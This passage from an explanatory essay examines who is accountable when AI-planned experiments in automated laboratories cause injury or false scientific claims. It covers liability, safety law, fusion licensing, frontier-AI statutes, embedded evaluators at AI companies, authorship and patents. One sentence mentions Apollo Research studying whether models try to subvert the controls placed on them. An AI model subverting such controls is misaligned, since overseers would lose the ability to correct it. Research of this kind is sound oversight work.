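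Ferreira da Silva and colleagues see a harder problem when agents act across several institutions, because it becomes less clear who is accountable. After an accident, a court will usually hold some person or organisation liable, but it may take years and may not pick the one that could have prevented the accident.

### One campaign and six parties

Suppose a university runs an automated laboratory with a planner rented from an AI company. One night, during an approved campaign on metal chlorides, the planner specifies a longer heating step. A furnace seal fails and corrosive gas escapes, injuring a technician who has come to clear a jam and a visitor in the corridor. A month later, a journal publishes a paper from the same campaign, and the main compound it reports turns out not to exist.

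| Party | Answerable for the gas release? | Answerable for the false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the university) | Yes, to the safety regulator and usually to the injured | It has to investigate if someone alleges misconduct |
| Principal investigator | To the university, and occasionally to a criminal court | Yes, as an author |
| Model developer | Possibly, if it sold the model for this use or hid a known fault | Rarely |
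| Equipment maker | Yes, if the seal or the manual was defective | Only if a faulty instrument caused the error |
| Funder | Rarely, though it can suspend the grant | It can bar applicants who committed misconduct |
| Journal | No | It has to correct or retract the paper |

The technician and the visitor are in different legal positions. In most of the United States, workers' compensation pays an injured employee regardless of who was at fault, but the employee generally cannot sue the employer for negligence. The technician could still sue the equipment maker, and perhaps the model developer. The visitor could sue all three. A graduate student who answers the alert at 3 a.m. may not count as an employee, depending on the state and the terms of the stipend, so a university should settle this before putting students on call.

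Contracts also affect who pays. Suppose a court puts the visitor's loss at $1 million and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the university, 20 per cent to the equipment maker and 10 per cent to the developer. In some states the visitor could collect the whole sum from the university, which would then try to recover $100,000 from the developer. If the rental contract caps that claim at a year's fees, say $20,000, the university loses the other $80,000. The official who signs such a contract is deciding who pays for accidents, possibly without the safety committee's knowledge.

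The developer would have a reasonable defence, because it supplied a general model and the university chose to connect it to a furnace and set the operating limits. The defence would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model for running laboratories, or had replaced it with a new version mid-campaign without telling anyone. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. The EU has largely settled this in its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A laboratory cannot use the directive to claim compensation for its own ruined equipment.

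Tobias and Wahab want people who know the experiment to be responsible for it, and to review and approve all plans and code. They ask developers to help by adding visual symbols and short plain-language summaries. Such review would work in a slow laboratory, but in a fast one nobody could read each plan properly, so their approval would mean little. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures. To avoid this, whoever approves a campaign should have the time to understand it and the power to refuse it.

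If the planner belongs to one institution and the furnace to another, the operator also has to know who authorised each command. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn against giving agents broad, long-lived credentials. They suggest signed, single-use permissions that software issues on demand. The operator could then trace each command to a person or institution that had authorised it. This would prevent disputes about who sent a command, though it would not prove that the person understood it.

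### Why a false claim is harder to pursue

The false paper may waste other laboratories' time and mislead their planners, but it probably has not caused harm that a court would compensate. Research misconduct rules are also poorly suited to this case. The US federal definition covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excludes honest error. A scientist who trusted a bad automatic fit has probably made an honest error, at least the first time. An author who publishes dozens of unchecked fits after the A-Lab correction is harder to excuse.

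The A-Lab case shows who answers for errors in practice. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that its errors could all have happened without a flaw in the robotics, so there was no equipment maker to blame, and the Berkeley team had trained much of the analysis software itself. Outside chemists checked the work, and the correction took more than two years. MIT had to act on the disowned productivity study because the author did not. Institutions can therefore correct the record when an author will not, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

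### Workplace and chemical safety law

Safety law already applies to automated laboratories, because employers have duties whatever tools they use. The US standard for laboratories, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces, requires a written chemical hygiene plan and a person responsible for it. The plan has to specify which operations need the employer's approval in advance, so a university could use it to require approval for campaigns without changing the law. The standard's definition of laboratory scale is dated, though. It refers to containers that one person can handle easily and safely, which is little help in judging a robot that handles thousands of them unattended.

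Different rules can apply to laboratories that look alike. Berkeley Lab, for example, belongs to the US Department of Energy, whose own worker-safety rule requires the contractors that run its laboratories to submit a written safety programme for the department's approval.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 protects visitors and neighbours as well as employees. It also places duties on companies that make or supply equipment for use at work. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. An employer that could not explain why its planner chose a dangerous step would struggle to prove this.

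In 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns while transferring a chemical that ignites in air. Prosecutors charged the university's governing board and her supervisor, Patrick Harran, with breaking labour-safety law. In 2012 the university accepted responsibility for the laboratory's conditions in an agreement that ended the charges against it. Harran reached a separate agreement in 2014 that included community service and a $10,000 payment but no admission of guilt. The case largely concerned training, protective clothing and supervision. In an automated laboratory, prosecutors might also ask who had set the limits and who had ignored the alerts.

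### Licences for fusion machines

Fusion law identifies an answerable party in advance, because somebody has to hold the licence. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion under its rules for byproduct material, which also cover radioactive materials in hospitals and industry, rather than its rules for nuclear power reactors. It published the details as a proposed rule on 26 February 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Proposes Regulatory Framework for Fusion* (2026). The commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) would extend the existing framework to fusion machines instead of creating a new one.

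The rule is not final. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, says that public comments closed in late May and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is not expected to publish the final version until 2027. The commission's legal deadline is 31 December 2027.

Not all developers have to wait for the proposed rule. Some states, called Agreement States, have taken over licensing certain radioactive materials. Foley & Lardner's *From Patchwork to Framework* explains that fusion machines already licensed by these states would stay under state oversight. Massachusetts, where Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, is an Agreement State. The proposed rule also covers waste, environmental reporting and the money set aside for dismantling a machine, so that a company cannot leave the clean-up to the public.

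The UK made a similar choice in the Energy Act 2023, which exempts fusion energy facilities from the nuclear site licence that a fission power station needs. In England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive regulate them.

Supporters of this approach argue that a fusion plasma stops by itself when conditions fail, whereas fission fuel needs cooling even after shutdown. The licence addresses the main hazards, which are radioactive tritium and machine parts that neutrons have made radioactive. If a learned controller causes a disruption that wrecks the inside of a tokamak but releases no radioactive material, the owner bears most of the loss and the radiation regulator may have little to investigate. If tritium escapes, the licence holder is answerable, whether a person or a neural network was controlling the magnets.

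### AI laws that bind the developer

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A planner built for one laboratory and used only there would probably qualify, whether the laboratory belongs to a university or a company. Gemini, Claude and GPT-6 would not, because their developers sell them for many purposes. A laboratory could therefore run an exempt planner on top of a model whose developer has duties under the Act. The laboratory could lose the exemption if it began selling the planner to factories.

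Three US states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
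| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar requirements, with an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these laws regulates laboratories as such, and they are aimed at much larger disasters than the gas release. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer would probably not have to report an injury to one technician unless it had lost control of the model. The laws are still useful to laboratories because a university choosing a planner can read the developer's published framework and, from 2028, ask about the results of its audit.

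When a developer runs its own laboratory, it is easier to decide whom to sue after an accident. At the one Google DeepMind is planning, for example, the same group of companies would employ the staff, operate the robots and supply the model. But there would also be no outside customer who might complain about the model before an accident happened.

### What public programmes require

Governments are paying for automated laboratories, which gives them a chance to set conditions. The largest programme is the US Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' supercomputers, datasets, AI models and automated equipment. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, the programme has named 26 national challenges, including achieving AI-driven autonomous laboratories. It has enlisted two dozen industrial partners, including start-ups in autonomous discovery.

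The executive order that launched the mission in November 2025 calls for user vetting, cybersecurity standards, compliance with export controls, and policies on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. These conditions mostly protect data and national interests. The order seems to let each laboratory decide how to approve a campaign or confirm a discovery.

The National Science Foundation makes its grants to institutions rather than individual scientists, so the institution has to obey safety law and investigate alleged misconduct. This is more complicated in the foundation's network of programmable cloud laboratories, where a researcher at one university could order an experiment from a second, using a planner run by a third. The network's rules should specify which of the three investigates a bad result.

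The UK's agreement with Google DeepMind includes research with the AI Security Institute on explainability, alignment and societal impact. Hassabis and colleagues mention no condition that would let the institute inspect the laboratory, read its records or stop a campaign. They say the company's own researchers will oversee the work. Research on explainability could eventually help an auditor understand why a planner chose a recipe, but the institute would study models in general rather than this laboratory's furnaces. The Health and Safety Executive has legal powers to enter and inspect workplaces, but it does not specialise in AI. The government could ask the institute to advise the executive's inspectors on the planner before the laboratory opens.

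### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Laboratories might benefit from a newer form of oversight, in which outside evaluators work on a company's premises with access to unpublished information. Two AI companies agreed to this in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they assess.

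Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

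The first results show that such evaluators can disagree with their host in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. But a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help rival developers. Readers know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

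OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

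Critics told NPR that the access fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

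The comparison with banks is only partly right, because bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, whereas these evaluators have access only by agreement. Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but it acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It also says that outside evaluators do not reduce its own accountability. The same principle should apply to laboratories, so that an operator cannot excuse missing a fault by pointing out that an evaluator missed it too.

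None of these arrangements was set up to oversee a materials laboratory, but the same method could work in one. An evaluator with a staff badge could read the experiment queue, alerts and approvals, watch a night shift and talk to the students who clear equipment jams. The evaluator could also pick ten powders from the shelf and send them to another laboratory for measurement. One person spending a day a week at each of five laboratories might be enough for a trial.

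Trade secrets would restrict reports on safety less than reports on scientific results. An evaluator can report that a laboratory ignored 12 over-temperature alarms without revealing what was in the furnace, but a report on whether a battery material is new would be almost useless without its composition. Embedded evaluators therefore seem better suited to finding unsafe practices in private laboratories than to confirming their discoveries for the public.

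### Authorship, credit and patents

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report a consensus that AI systems cannot be accountable authors. The reason is that an author has to answer questions, correct errors and accept the consequences. Companies differ on whether to list AI systems as authors. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists Claude as an author of mathematical papers, while OpenAI signs as a company. Listing a model as an author may describe the work honestly, but a journal still needs a person who will reply when somebody finds a mistake.

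A dispute in autumn 2026 was about credit rather than error. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

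Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search. The company told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Both accounts could be true, because two groups searching similar databases may well find the same thing. A full record of what people told the agents would help outsiders judge how much the agents did by themselves. A laboratory that discusses unpublished work with a rented model should keep its own dated records and check what the contract allows the supplier to do with the conversations.

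Patent law gives laboratories a reason to emphasise what people contributed. Tobias and Wahab explain that US law requires a person to have conceived the invention, and that patent offices have rejected applications naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. An Australian judge accepted DABUS in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year. Tobias and Wahab did not see how anyone could patent a material if people had supplied only the objective and the constraints and then left the machines to work for weeks. They fear that being unable to patent such materials would discourage investment, since trade secrets give weaker protection.

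A laboratory may therefore want to tell a patent office that its scientists conceived a material, tell investors that its AI discovered it, and tell a court that nobody could have foreseen what the planner would do. An overseer can compare these statements with one another and with the provenance record.

### Whether laboratories need rules of their own

People who think existing rules suffice have a strong case on physical harm. The operator's duties do not depend on how it chose an experiment, so nobody has to prove that the AI was at fault. Most automated laboratories handle small quantities, and there is no public record of frequent serious accidents. A new licence would take a university group months of paperwork, while a company with a legal department could handle it easily. It could also tie the rules to today's technology. However, liability mostly applies after the damage is done,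 deters an operator only from harms that somebody can trace and prove, and does little to prevent false claims.

The case for a separate licence or accreditation draws on precedent. *Safe-SDL* points out that radioactive materials and genetic engineering each led to their own safety rules, and argues that ordinary laboratory rules assume a trained person is present to notice trouble. A licence would require someone to check the limits and interlocks before an accident, and it could name a responsible individual, as licences for radioactive materials commonly name a radiation safety officer. Accreditation could also cover the quality of results. Many testing laboratories already seek accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff competence, calibration and the validity of results.

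It is hard to decide which laboratories need the licence. Tobias and Wahab put the A-Lab at level four, the highest level they found in the literature, while *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* puts it at level five, so a rule based on autonomy would depend on which scale the regulator chose. It would make more sense to base the rule on hazard, such as how much toxic or flammable material a laboratory handles with nobody present, and on whether it accepts outside orders. A group that mixes food dyes overnight would then face no new requirements. Tobias and Wahab take a cautious version of this view. They want professional safety bodies to publish guides first, and would consider making technical safeguards compulsory once the safeguards are proven to work. They also warn that one widely publicised accident could set back the whole field, which gives responsible operators a reason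 to want minimum standards for the others.

Funders and journals could act fastest and have the most influence over false claims. Both have good precedents to follow. If an institution receives money from the US National Institutes of Health for any recombinant DNA research, all such research there must follow the agency's rules, including projects that somebody else pays for. Many chemistry journals require researchers who report new crystal structures to submit their data to an automatic checking program called checkCIF. A journal could similarly require raw powder patterns, a dated novelty search and the name of the person who approved each fit. A funder could ask for the results of planted-fault tests before renewing a grant.

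Such conditions work only if someone can check that they are met. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite analyses showing that journals' disclosure rules have done little to curb undisclosed AI-assisted writing. They propose using software to record AI contributions automatically instead of relying on authors to report them. They also propose that software check citations and reported results when authors submit a paper.

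Private laboratories are the main gap in this approach. A company that takes no public grants and publishes no papers can ignore both funders and journals. Its investors and insurers could ask for the same evidence, but they have no duty to tell the public what they find. A hazard-based licence would add the most for these laboratories, because it would apply whether or not the company wanted public money or a publication. A regulator could start with a short register of laboratories that run hazardous work unattended, listing the person answerable for each one and a telephone number that works at night.
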